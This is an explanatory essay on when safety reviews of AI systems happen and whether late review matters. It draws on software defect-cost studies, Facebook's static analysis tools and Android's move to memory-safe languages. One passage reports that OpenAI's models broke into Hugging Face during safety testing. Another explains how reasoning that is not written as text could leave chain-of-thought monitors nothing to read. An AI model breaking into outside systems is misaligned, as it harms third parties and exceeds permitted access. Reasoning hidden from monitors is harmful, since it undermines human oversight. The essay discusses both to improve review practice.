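# When Safety Review Happens in AI Development, and Whether Late Review Changes Anything

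## The points at which an AI system can be reviewed

A safety review examines an AI system for possible harm, and its result should inform a decision about that system, such as whether to release a model, let staff use it, or build it in the planned form at all. Reviewers can be the developer's own employees, outside specialists, government bodies or a customer's staff, and their access varies. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that a developer's internal teams may have full access to a model's workings and training process, while outside researchers often can only give the system inputs and study its outputs.

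Review has mostly meant tests shortly before public release. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, says in its essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that many leading developers' safety policies focus on these tests, as has past work by outside testers, including METR. Some testers now have very little time for them, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

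Engineers in older industries do safety work throughout development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI with aircraft engines. An engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and the bird-strike test is one step among many. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that the written safety arguments for advanced AI mostly come after development and rely on the developer's failure to find a problem.

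Testing at the end has the advantage of examining the system people will use. METR accepts that pre-release tests suit products whose main danger is to the buyer, such as cars and toys. But these tests come too late to prevent harm that arises before release, and they may find faults that are no longer practical to remove. A late review may also fail because nobody has to act on its findings, and holding it six months earlier would not help. The central question is how much of a review's effect comes from its timing and how much from the reviewers' leverage, meaning their practical ability to change a design or a decision.

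### The stages of development

Developers begin with architecture and data. An AI model's architecture consists of the basic design choices that later work builds on, including the network's design and its form of reasoning. Commercial developers publish little about these choices, so the clearest example comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 language models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains that in three of every four layers of the network, the model can look back over only the previous 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), partly to keep down the cost of running it. Most of the rest of the design came from the previous generation, Olmo 2. Because developers can reuse an architecture in later models, problems missed when it was reviewed can carry over too.

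Changing a model's architecture after training starts usually means throwing away the training done so far. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why a safety reviewer might care about the choice of architecture. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which can carry out a long series of reasoning steps only by writing intermediate results as text. People or monitoring software can read that text and sometimes find signs of misbehaviour. Researchers have been trying out architectures that do the intermediate steps in lists of numbers instead, and such a model might write nothing for a reviewer to read. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to proceed with such a design at all. Feakins and colleagues recommend that management discuss the matter before development begins.

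Training data is easier to revise before training begins, because deleting a text afterward does not remove what the model has learned from it.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches the model to predict text. For the version of Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, also called weights), it took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model. The team had 1,024 specialised chips for the project, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole at $2.75 million. Leading commercial models need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Once this stage is over, changing what the model has read means paying for much of it again. METR counts training as harder to reverse than internal use or release, for a different reason: a company can stop using a model or take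 it offline, but the weights remain as something to steal. (It could delete them, at the price of the training run.)

Post-training shapes how the pretrained model behaves through example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for correct ones. Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days. The team ran each step several times with different settings, because the theory is not yet good enough to predict the best ones. Repeating steps is normal at this stage, but a developer who goes back to an earlier step has to redo and retest the later steps that build on it.

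Training produces a candidate snapshot, which is the saved version of the model that the developer proposes to release. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the developer might prefer an earlier snapshot if the model's reasoning becomes harder to read as training goes on. Test results apply only to the snapshot tested, so evaluators have to repeat at least some of the tests after further training. This retesting is the main burden of reconsidering which snapshot to release. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) calls for auditors to check cryptographically that the version in use is the one the evaluators tested.

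The developer's own staff and systems may use the model before the public does, which is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will all be used internally first. A company can switch off internal access quickly but cannot easily undo the work already done with the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as upstream of release, because a model that speeds up research helps determine what the company builds next.

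Harm can also happen at this point or earlier. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing in July 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that release is no longer the important barrier, and some evaluators now want outside testing during training. METR had already asked for, at a minimum, tests before widespread internal use.

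Release makes the model available to customers or the public. A company that runs the model on its own computers can still withdraw it, but doing so breaks whatever customers have built on it. Once a company has published the weights for download, it cannot get the copies back.

Developers keep updating models after release, and each update can be reviewed. If an update is faulty, returning to the previous version is fairly easy if the company has kept it. Correcting the fault is harder. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that fixes to a deployed system have to come quickly, which rules out full retraining. A corrected update also does not undo what happened to the people who used the faulty one.

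Another company, such as a bank or a news organisation, may then adopt the model for its own service. Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI this way. The adopting company usually cannot retrain the model, but it can pick a different supplier, restrict the uses or add checks. These options become more expensive once it has signed a contract, trained its staff and reorganised their work around the tool.

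### Changing the model and changing the product

The model is the trained network, in practice a very large file of weights. The product is the model plus everything around it, including the standing instructions sent with each request, the filters that screen questions and answers, the tools, and the rules about who can log in.

One model can support quite different products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the launch of a single model under two names in June 2026. Fable 5, the version for general use, had safeguards that redirected questions on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes caught harmless requests. Mythos 5, which had the same weights but lacked the safeguards in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic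 kept this arrangement for the versions it released in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and let organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for the less restricted one.

Changes to a product, such as adding a filter, are quick and reversible, and they can differ from one customer to the next. But they leave the dangerous ability in the model's weights, where a thief, an employee with unfiltered access, or a user who gets around the filter could still use it. A filter may be entirely adequate against casual misuse by customers, but it does very little about a model that misbehaves inside the company before the filter is in place.

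### Five kinds of change

A review can lead to five kinds of change, here from smallest to largest:

1. A filter or instruction around the model. The weights stay the same, and the developer can often add or remove the safeguard within days.
2. A delay or restricted access. The model again stays the same, but fewer people get it, or they get it later.
3. Further post-training. The weights change, for instance so that the model refuses certain requests. This is possible even after release: the Olmo team went on with one post-training run for another 21 days, on 224 chips, and published the result as Olmo 3.1. (They wanted better performance, not more safety, but the procedure is similar.)
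4. Retraining on different data. The developer removes or adds material, repeats some or all of pretraining, and then has to repeat post-training as well. For Olmo 3 a complete repeat would take something like the original 56 days.
5. A different architecture. This adds research to the cost of retraining, because somebody has to find out whether the new design works. The 56 days leave such research out; Ettinger and colleagues had developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before they applied it to the large one.

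A review may also change nothing, which can be the right result if the system was fine.

The order reflects how deeply each change alters the system, and it matches cost only roughly. Holding back a commercial model for a year could easily cost more than another week of post-training. A deeper change is also not always better, since a developer has no reason to rebuild the network if a filter removes the danger.

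Proposals for regulation mostly concern the upper part of this list. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that if a model fails its pre-release tests, regulators could require more tests, more safeguards around the model, or more post-training on different data. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, covers a model's whole life. Its examples of safety measures include cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and widening access in stages. Neither document lists a different architecture as an option, though the chapter allows other measures.

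### Three questions about a review

A review can fail to prevent harm because it came too late, because the reviewers looked for the wrong thing, or because no one had to act on the findings. People tend to say that the review came too late without separating these causes.

Suppose a company is building a model to answer customers' questions for a chain of pharmacies. Two months before launch, reviewers test whether it will explain how to make poisons. It refuses, and they pass it. Nobody tests the doses it gives for children, which are often wrong because its training data contained outdated tables. The review left plenty of time for further post-training, but the reviewers tested for the wrong thing.

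Suppose instead that the reviewers do test the doses that week and report the errors to the head of product, who launches on schedule anyway. The review happened in time and covered the right subject, but nobody was required to act on it. Or suppose that the company's rules forbid a launch with such errors, and the reviewers find them the evening before, so the launch stops. The company can then block every question about children's doses by morning, or it can postpone for months and retrain the model without the old tables. The rule that stopped the launch doesn't specify which of these the company must do.

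The head of product could ignore the report because it came from an advisory review, whose result decision-makers may overrule. The errors found on the last evening counted as a blocking finding, a result that stops a release under the organisation's own rules. Such rules usually apply at a gate, a point that a project may not pass without approval from a named person or body.

An AI system can be reviewed before the end of its development. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026), which covers AI in industrial devices, sets four gates during development so that each layer is tested before the next is built on it. The first gate checks whether the hardware starts up reliably. Companies that sign up to the European Commission chapter promise to continue a model's development, sale or use only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. They must do a full assessment at least before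 the model goes on the market, and lighter tests at earlier points that they set themselves, such as after a certain amount of training.

Timing and power affect each other. Reviewers who can delay a release for as long as necessary can turn a late review into something like an early one, but this gets harder with every stage and does nothing about harm that has already happened during training or internal use. Reviewers without power may also get less time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give outside testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short testing windows to that dependence.

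It can be hard to tell from outside which of the three things went wrong. A company's own records are a better guide. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes that auditors read the unedited minutes of the board and its risk committee to check whether the company put any model into use while documented safety concerns were unresolved.

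## Do late fixes cost more? Evidence from 171 software projects

Software engineers have argued since the 1970s that early review saves money. A mistake in the plan for a program is cheap to correct while the plan is only a document. Once programmers have built on it, they may have to rewrite hundreds of lines of code and redo the tests and manuals. The usual figure for the difference in cost is 100 to 1. The first item in Barry Boehm and Victor Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001) is that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than doing so during requirements and design, when a team decides what the software must do and how to organise it.

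If a ratio like that held for AI systems, it would be a strong reason to review them early, however much or little power the reviewers had. It would also affect how developers ought to work in general. Kent Beck, a pioneer of the "agile" methods that build software in short cycles, argued that if the cost of a change rises only slowly, a team should make its decisions as late as possible. If the cost rises steeply, he thought, his own method was impossible, according to O'Reilly's *Does the Cost of Fixing Software Increase over the Project Life Cycle?*

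### Where the figure came from

The 100 to 1 ratio comes from reports that four organisations made in 1976 and 1977 about their large software projects. The four were IBM, the telephone company GTE, the defence contractor TRW, and Bell Labs, which worked on the Safeguard missile defence system. According to Boehm's chapter *How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, published by O'Reilly, they found fairly consistently that a change after delivery cost about 100 times as much as one made during the requirements phase. Boehm combined their results in one chart in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*.

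Most later authors seem to have taken the curve from that book. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the citations and found that nearly all led to the book or to Boehm's related papers. The four organisations' data points are unavailable, and for two of the organisations it is unclear whether "cost" meant working hours or money. Menzies and colleagues found only five later sources with evidence from real projects, and one appears to rest on a survey.

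One of the five was a 2004 NASA study, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, which estimated costs for systems such as large spacecraft and military aircraft, partly by using a hypothetical project. It also listed nine sets of ratios from earlier sources. Menzies and colleagues looked these up and found that only Boehm's used data from real projects, and that four of the others were fictitious examples.

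A second version of the claim looks more precise. In this version, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing, and 60 to 100 after release. The numbers come from a textbook by Roger Pressman, who cited 1981 course notes from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit, in *Rubric*, found that the institute was an internal training programme for IBM employees, with an address in Los Angeles, and that it changed its name before 1982. He found no sign that it had done the research itself. If there were ever any project data, they date from 1981 at the latest and possibly from as early as 1967. IBM's website still refers to "an earlier study by IBM" on the cost of defects found after release.

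The claim has also reached security policy. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants software companies to build security in from the start, and it asked its outside advisers what economic obstacles stood in the way. Under the heading "Fact or Myth?", the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Secure By Design* (2024) examines the belief that fixing security flaws early saves money. The advisers found the same two sources, the IBM institute and Boehm, and couldn't establish what costs Boehm's ratio included. Newer reports on the cost of security breaches didn't help, because they contain no figures for flaws fixed before a breach.

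The committee noted that people in the field generally accept the belief despite "the lack of hard numbers". It did not conclude that the belief was false, but it recommended studies to test it. It said that if those studies show no measurable financial effect, it may make sense to stop arguing for secure development on financial grounds.

### How Menzies and colleagues measured the cost

Menzies and colleagues had better data than most of their predecessors because the teams they studied used the Team Software Process. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed this way of working and collects records from the teams that use it. Developers time their work with a stopwatch tool and subtract interruptions. When they fix a mistake that got past the stage where it was made, they log both that stage and the stage where they fixed it. A coach checks the records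 before sending them in.

By November 2014 the institute had records of 212 projects, with 47,376 logged defects. The researchers dropped 41 projects with fewer than 30 defects each, which left 171, all completed between 2006 and 2014. A "defect" here is any change that a finished piece of work needs to be correct, so a spelling mistake counts if a reviewer catches it. About a quarter of the fixes concerned documentation, such as comments and messages.

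The researchers calculated the time per fix by dividing the total working time spent on a task, such as an inspection meeting or a test run, by the number of defects removed in that task. If three people spend 30 minutes inspecting a design and remove nine defects, they have done 90 minutes of work, so each defect counts as 10 minutes. This includes the time spent finding a defect as well as correcting it. When a slow test turns up a single defect, the whole test time is assigned to that defect, which exaggerates the time late fixes take. Averaging over a session also hides differences between defects, such as one difficult defect among eight trivial ones.

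They also had to say what would count as confirmation. They defined the "delayed issue effect" as the claim that issues are *very much* harder to resolve the longer they remain, and took "very much" to mean that the effort at one phase exceeds the sum of the efforts at all earlier phases:

$$m_j > \sum_{i=1}^{j-1} m_i$$

Costs that double at each phase (1, 2, 4, 8) just meet this condition, and Boehm's ratios, which the NASA study gives as 1, 5, 10 and 50, meet it easily. But the condition gets harder to meet with each added phase. If a fix takes 10 minutes at each of the first six phases, it has to take more than an hour at the seventh. A manager might well care about an increase to 30 minutes, which wouldn't meet the condition.

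The study used a statistical procedure to rank groups of fix times. It gave two groups different ranks only if the difference was significant at the 99% level and large enough that, roughly speaking, a fix drawn at random from the slower group would take longer than one from the faster group at least 60% of the time.

### What they found

The table shows some of the results, in minutes per defect. Unit tests check one piece of a program, integration tests check the pieces together, system tests check the whole, and acceptance tests involve the users. The slowest tenth of fixes took longer than the time in the last column.

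| Mistake arose in | Developers removed it at | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Requirements review | 8 | 35 |
| Planning | Unit test | 24 | 53 |
| Requirements | Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Requirements | Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Requirements | Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| Requirements | System test | 24 | 126 |
| Design | Design review | 11 | 37 |
| Design | Integration test | 17 | 75 |
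| Design | Acceptance test | 14 | 44 |
| Code | Code review | 10 | 35 |
| Code | System test | 13 | 47 |
| Code | Acceptance test | 16 | 60 |

None of these increases is close to 100 to 1. Requirements mistakes took a median of 13 minutes to fix at requirements review, 33 at integration test and 24 at system test, so the largest increase was about two and a half times. Coding mistakes took 10 minutes at code review and 13 at system test, an increase of 30% (misstated as 130% in the paper's text). The only significant difference was for planning mistakes, which took three times as long at unit test as at requirements review. Their median of 24 minutes at unit test also exceeds the two earlier medians combined (8 and 11), so this case meets the strict definition too.

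The result surprised people who knew the field. Wilson (2021), reviewing *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, wrote that he had taught the steep curve for over twenty years, and that all four undergraduate textbooks he still owned taught it too. Menzies and colleagues had asked 16 professional developers and 30 researchers how strongly they agreed with a version of the claim that concerned mistakes in requirements. The median score was 5 out of 5 among developers and 4 among researchers.

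Menzies and colleagues report "no evidence for the delayed issue effect", which is a fair summary if the effect means the textbook curve. It doesn't mean that late fixes take the same time as early ones. Fix times vary so much that a real doubling could easily fail a strict statistical test. For requirements mistakes removed at system test, the middle half of the times covers a range of 108 minutes. Wherever the researchers had enough defects to report a median for integration test, it was between 1.4 and 2.5 times the median at the first review. Some of this increase may come from the overhead of testing, which their method includes.

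### One project in more detail

Derek Jones, who has collected and reanalysed more than 600 sets of software data, found a similar tendency in a single large project. Its records come from the same institute and the same Team Software Process. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) describes the project as safety-critical work that ran from requirements to the end of development, whereas many teams get their requirements from someone else and mostly write code.

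In Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Jones plotted about 7,000 of the project's defects and found that fix time rose roughly with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and detecting it. A mistake detected after four phases would therefore take about twice as long to fix as one detected after one phase. Jones made simplifying assumptions, such as treating the steps between neighbouring phases as equal. He thought a better model might change the curve's shape, but that the curve would probably still slope upward.

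This is one project, so it cannot overturn the larger study, but the two are compatible. Both suggest that late fixes cost perhaps two or three times as much as early ones, and Jones dismisses claims of much larger increases as folklore.

He also points out that looking for mistakes costs something, which advocates of early review tend to leave out. People may be unwilling to read a requirements document but happy to try a running program, and some coding mistakes appear only when the parts come together. In such cases, early detection can cost more than late detection. On the other hand, Nichols found that tools that scan source code for errors did not slow initial development, because developers found and fixed problems much faster with them than they would have in testing. Whether early detection costs more therefore depends on the method. Boehm and Basili reported that colleagues who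 read each other's work catch a median of about 60% of defects. They also reported that reading, scanning and testing catch different kinds of defects, so a team that did all its checking at the start would miss some.

### How far the result reaches

The 171 projects were mostly small, with a median duration of 61 days and a median team size of six. Among the 117 projects with line counts, the median was about 4,200 lines of code. The longest project ran for more than five years. Many projects made banking systems, consumer applications or engineering design tools, though 19 were in aviation and 15 in medical devices. The steep curve might still appear in only the big or critical projects. Menzies and colleagues tried splitting the data, but their two largest subsets held 17 and 12 projects, too few to tell.

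All of the teams also used the same process, in which developers check their own work against a list of the mistakes they tend to make, and then colleagues inspect it. The teams removed 44% of their defects before anyone began coding. Menzies and colleagues argue that the process mainly records what a team does and could not have eliminated a strong effect by itself. Elsewhere they call it a mature process whose primary purpose is to reduce risk, and they decline to generalise beyond teams that use it, which seems the safer position. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed and promotes the process, as they disclose. If frequent early review kept late fixes from taking more effort, the flat curve is partly a result of that review, and a team that skipped it could not count on the same result.

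The data stop before delivery, but the famous ratio compares fixes made before delivery with fixes made after it. Menzies and colleagues reasonably answer that the older charts already showed 40-fold to 100-fold increases by the end of development, which should have been visible in the new data. Still, some costs begin only at delivery. Jones pointed out to a reader that if a device has no internet connection, the customer has to send it back or the company has to send somebody out. A 1995 report from the telecoms company Nortel found that the cost of patching software in the field rose exponentially compared with fixing it at system test. Forrest Shull, one of the four researchers, had earlier held online workshops with colleagues in which participants from Toshiba and IBM gave ratios of 137 to 1 and 117 to 1 for large projects, without the data to check them.

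The researchers also did not separate serious defects from minor ones. NASA's Johnson Space Center had found earlier that certain non-critical defects took nearly as little time to fix late in a project (1.5 hours) as early (1.2 hours). Boehm's 1980 data also showed costs rising less steeply for small projects, and by 2001 he and Basili put the ratio of late to early fix costs at about 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems. Boehm and his critics therefore disagree much less about such systems than the slogan suggests.

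### Flaws in the architecture

Most of the fixes in the 171 projects took minutes. Even when requirements mistakes remained until system test, nine out of ten took about two hours or less to fix. These are ordinary defects, such as a wrong condition in a loop or a missing error message. An architectural flaw is different because much of the later work depends on the faulty decision.

Such flaws may also be largely absent from the records. A team that rebuilt half its system to fix one would probably plan the rebuild as new work, so the hours would not appear under a defect. If rebuilding was too expensive, the team would live with the flaw, leaving no fix to time. The study could therefore have missed the late-found flaws that would take the most work to fix, even if some of its projects had them.

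The limited evidence on architecture comes mostly from Boehm and people who worked with his data, and it suggests that architectural fixes take more effort. The best example is a missile defence system with about a million lines of code, which Walker Royce described in 1998. Design changes, including changes to the architecture, took only about twice the effort of changes to the code or the tests, and the effort per fix rose slowly as the project went on. Boehm credits a development process that dealt with the architectural risks first. He and Basili explain that a good architecture confines most fixes to small, separate modules, so a programmer can change one without disturbing the others. Royce's project is evidence that late fixes can still take little effort in a very large system when the architecture is sound, but it doesn't show how much effort is needed when a team discovers late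 that the architecture is wrong.

*The ROI of Systems Engineering* comes closer to that question. It analyzes 161 projects in the database behind COCOMO II, a model that Boehm and others built for estimating software costs. It compares projects that defined their architecture and resolved risks minimally with projects that did so very thoroughly, after adjusting for other influences on cost. The difference in cost was 18% for small projects and 92% for very large ones. These figures are for whole projects, so they can't be compared with the minutes per defect in the table, but they suggest that size matters a great deal. *Economic Value of Systems Engineering*, an article in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, similarly reports that small projects can quickly make up for neglected early design, while very large ones incur extremely large penalties.

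Some design problems can't be solved by a series of small fixes. Slides from INCOSE (2015), the professional society for systems engineers, describe a large system whose original architecture was a modified version of a standard one, but whose required response time called for a custom design with many cache processors. "Build it quickly, tune or fix it later" is highly risky in such a case, because tuning the old design does not turn it into the new one. Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods for checking software designs, reviewed the research for his newsletter Computer Things (2021) and tentatively reached a similar view. He cites an analysis by Dewayne Perry in which the bugs that took longest to fix, six days or more, included unacceptable performance of the whole system and features that interfered with one another. Wayne thinks such problems are easier to catch in requirements and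 models than in finished code.

Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that the delayed issue effect may still hold for a baseline architecture, where bad early decisions may be too expensive to change. They mention the US Defense Department, which sets a baseline architecture in advance, such as the design of an aircraft carrier, and develops smaller applications within it more flexibly. They have no evidence for or against the effect in architecturally complex systems.

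For AI, the study applies mainly to the shallower kinds of change. A filter that blocks harmless questions, or a badly worded standing instruction, is much like an ordinary software defect, and there is little reason to assume that correcting it a month later takes many times more work. Anyone who wants such problems reviewed earlier needs another argument, for example that developers are more likely to act on a warning about code they are still writing.

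An AI model's architecture is harder to change late. Late software fixes are quick only when developers can change one module and leave the rest alone, and a trained network has no parts that can be replaced so easily. The times in the table don't include anything like the retraining that a new network design usually requires. The 100 to 1 ratio shouldn't be applied to architecture changes either, because nobody has measured it for them. But even without Boehm's curve, developers know roughly what retraining would cost, which is reason enough to hear a reviewer's doubts about the architecture before the training run starts.

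## Security checks moved earlier: code analysis at Facebook and safer languages in Android

Security engineers call it "shifting left" when a team moves its security checks to an earlier stage of development, because project charts usually show the earlier stages on the left. DevSecOps is the practice of building such checks into the everyday work of writing, testing and running software. The best-known evidence that developers are more likely to act on a warning about code they are still writing comes from Facebook's use of a program called Infer.

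### Infer's warnings, overnight and during code review

Infer is a static analysis tool, which checks a program's source code for bugs without running the program. It summarizes roughly what each procedure can do, then uses that summary to check other procedures that rely on it. This lets it find mistakes that a person reading one file would probably miss. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, Infer found a line that used a result without checking whether it was empty, and the empty result came from several procedure calls away.

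*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways of delivering warnings from Infer, Facebook's code analysis tool. At first, Infer ran once a night on all the code of Facebook's Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them. The developers acted on almost none. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms, so most of the ignored warnings probably pointed to real bugs.

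The team then ran Infer whenever a developer submitted a change for code review, in which colleagues read the change before it joins the shared code. Infer posted its warnings as comments on the change, as a human reviewer would, usually within 15 to 20 minutes. The fix rate rose from near zero to over 70%, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms stayed the same. Facebook reported a fix rate of around 80% when it released Infer to the public.

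Facebook's developers gave two reasons. Someone who gets a warning about old code has to put aside their current problem and recall a different one, which takes time, but during code review they already have the change in mind. A warning during review is also more likely to concern the person who receives it. The right person for an old bug can be hard to find, and the person who caused it may have left the company. Distefano and colleagues add that if the tool took an hour or more, its comments could come too late to be useful even in code review.

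### What else changed along with the timing

This was a before-and-after comparison at one company, the nightly trial was tiny, and several things changed at once. The nightly run covered the whole app, including old code, while the review comments normally covered only issues that the new change had introduced. A bug that has been in an app for years without causing complaints may matter less. The Infer team also had to guess who should deal with an old issue, while a comment on a new change went to its author.

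Colleagues could also see the comments, and they had to approve the change before it could be merged. Ignoring a comment was presumably more awkward than ignoring an item on someone else's list, so part of the increase may have come from the reviewers' power to block the change rather than from the timing of the warnings. To separate these effects, Facebook would have needed an experiment, such as delaying some developers' warnings about their own new code until the next morning.

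The fix rate also measures repairs rather than prevented harm. Facebook counts a review warning as acted on if the developer updates the change and the warning goes away, whether or not the bug would have affected a user.

A second Facebook tool, Zoncolan, is evidence that a late list of warnings can work if it goes to the right people. Zoncolan finds places where untrusted data, such as text typed by a user, can reach sensitive parts of the website's code. It periodically scans all of that code, over 100 million lines, and security engineers review the results and file tasks for the product teams. It also checks every new change, and the security engineer on call can block one that introduces a vulnerability. In six months, the checks on new changes prevented 211 severe issues and the scans of existing code found another 122. The scans covered more kinds of problem, since Facebook had turned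 on only about a third of Zoncolan's categories for new changes. But the security engineers also had to read the scan results as part of their job, while the developers who got Infer's nightly warnings did not have to read them.

Both tools mostly led to small repairs that left the software's design unchanged. An exception was a project to rebuild part of the Android app so that it could do several things at once. This change of architecture risked "data races", in which two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and at least one of them alters it. The Infer team adapted a tool they were already developing, and developers used it to make more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018. Benjamin Jaeger, an Android engineer at Facebook, said the rebuilding would not have been tenable without Infer. Finding small bugs quickly can therefore make a larger design change practical.

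### False alarms

The main objection to checking code earlier and more often is that the tools produce too many false alarms. Over two-thirds of the papers reviewed in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) cite false alarms as a recurring problem. A developer may spend hours investigating a reported flaw that doesn't exist, and then trust the tool less. Earlier research discussed in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) found that developers also ignore warnings that are hard to understand or that give them nothing to act on.

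Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, measured how often warnings were false at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. They collected 433 warnings about three common types of bug in its advertising software, of which 105 were real. They had already discarded many false alarms with incomplete records. With those included, more than 90% of the warnings were false. The five developers and reviewers they interviewed said that checking a warning takes about 10 minutes. If the developer judges it false, a second person checks it.

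That works out to about an hour spent on false alarms for each real bug in the data, or three hours if nine in ten warnings are false. This is more time than an early fix typically saved in the 171 software projects. At Tencent's rate, early scanning probably takes more working time than it saves, so the case for it depends on the bugs it keeps from reaching users.

Tencent's developers check the warnings anyway, because the scan is a gate: the tool scans every change, and somebody has to examine each warning. At Facebook, developers ignored a short nightly list on which most of the warnings were real. False alarms certainly waste time, but they can't explain what happened to that list. Whether anyone has to respond seems to matter at least as much. (The two companies differ in many other ways, so this is suggestive at best.)

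Language models can do much of the checking. The most accurate method Du and colleagues tried identifies the conditions that must all hold for the program to reach the suspected bug, then has a language model judge whether they can all hold at once. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, for 12 cents or less per warning. It also threw out 12% to 25% of the real bugs. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, but a company using such a filter still has to decide how many real bugs it is willing to miss.

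Facebook handled the same trade-off by sending different warnings to different people. Zoncolan comments on a change only for categories of bug where it is very reliable. Less certain warnings go to the security engineer on call, and the rest are left for the scan of the whole codebase. Software developers therefore see few false alarms, and security engineers can still look at all the warnings.

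Scanners also miss flaws, and it is easy to overestimate how many they catch. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) tested several scanners on successive versions of the same programs. A 2021 release of the scanner CodeQL seemed to detect a flaw in HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, but its warning was in a different file from the one the developers later repaired.

### Field studies of DevSecOps

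Zahan and Williams (2025) looked beyond a single company in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, studying 146,951 packages from npm, the main collection of reusable JavaScript code. Scorecard, an automated tool, rated each project's security practices, such as code review and the use of a scanner. They then matched projects that scored above the median with lower-scoring ones of similar age, size, popularity and activity.

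The higher-scoring projects had about two fewer open vulnerabilities, against an average of 16. Part of this difference may come from the scoring itself, because Scorecard's overall score includes a check for unfixed vulnerabilities. But among the 15% of packages with suitable data, the higher-scoring projects took about 75 days longer to replace components with known flaws, against an average of nearly three years. Larger and newer projects with good practices were faster, so the practices may mainly be a burden for small, old projects with few contributors.

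Using a scanner was not among the five best predictors of any outcome, and practices outside the top five had almost no predictive value. This suggests that installing a scanner is not enough. Scanners may still help, because Scorecard detects only whether a project has one, not whether anyone fixes what it finds. All the data also came from a single point in time, so they can't show whether the good practices came before the lower number of flaws.

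*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined repair times in Maven, a similar collection for Java, across 1,677 cases in which a project adopted a security fix from a component it used. In a sample of 171 proposals and discussions linked to these cases, projects took 9 days to adopt updates proposed by bots and 89 days to adopt those proposed by developers. The bots may have handled the easier updates. No proposal or discussion was linked to 42% of the adoptions, so a study that counts only the bots' proposals makes repair look much faster than it is.

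Other recent studies rely on developers' opinions. For *Integrating DAST in Kanban and CI/CD*, Thool and Brown (2025) followed one organisation as it tried to make automated attacks on its running web application part of its normal workflow, and interviewed the team about the difficulties. For *Automating Static Code Analysis Through CI/CD Pipeline Integration*, Wadhams and Reinhold (2026) added a scanner to the steps that prepare code for release. The developers liked the quick feedback, though the scanner took some learning and could interrupt their work. These opinions help a team planning something similar, but they don't show whether fewer flaws reached users.

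### Ruling out a class of flaw

When Facebook's engineers designed Zoncolan, they started from a list of serious past security bugs. Distefano and colleagues explain that most of those bugs could no longer happen, because the programming language or a framework for building web pages now prevented them. The phrase "shift left" tends to cover this kind of prevention as well as earlier checks, but the two work differently. A check produces a warning that somebody still has to act on, while a safer design makes the mistake hard for developers to make. For an AI model, the choice of training data is a closer parallel to safer design than any test of the trained model.

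The best-documented example is memory safety in Android, Google's operating system for phones. In the languages C and C++, programmers themselves have to make sure that a program doesn't write beyond the memory reserved for, say, a photo, or keep using that memory after giving it up. If they make a mistake, an attacker may be able to send a specially made photo that overwrites neighbouring data and takes control of the program. Memory-safe languages prevent most such mistakes. Java and Kotlin do this largely through checks while the program runs. Rust does much of it beforehand, because its compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects code that breaks the language's rules.

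Memory-safety bugs had been the largest source of Android's vulnerabilities since its first release, according to the Android Open Source Project. Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code and left most of the old code in place. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 (Google, 2024) to 36% in 2022 (Google, 2022) and 24% in 2024 (Google, 2024). Shortly before the end of 2025, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the year's share was below 20% for the first time.

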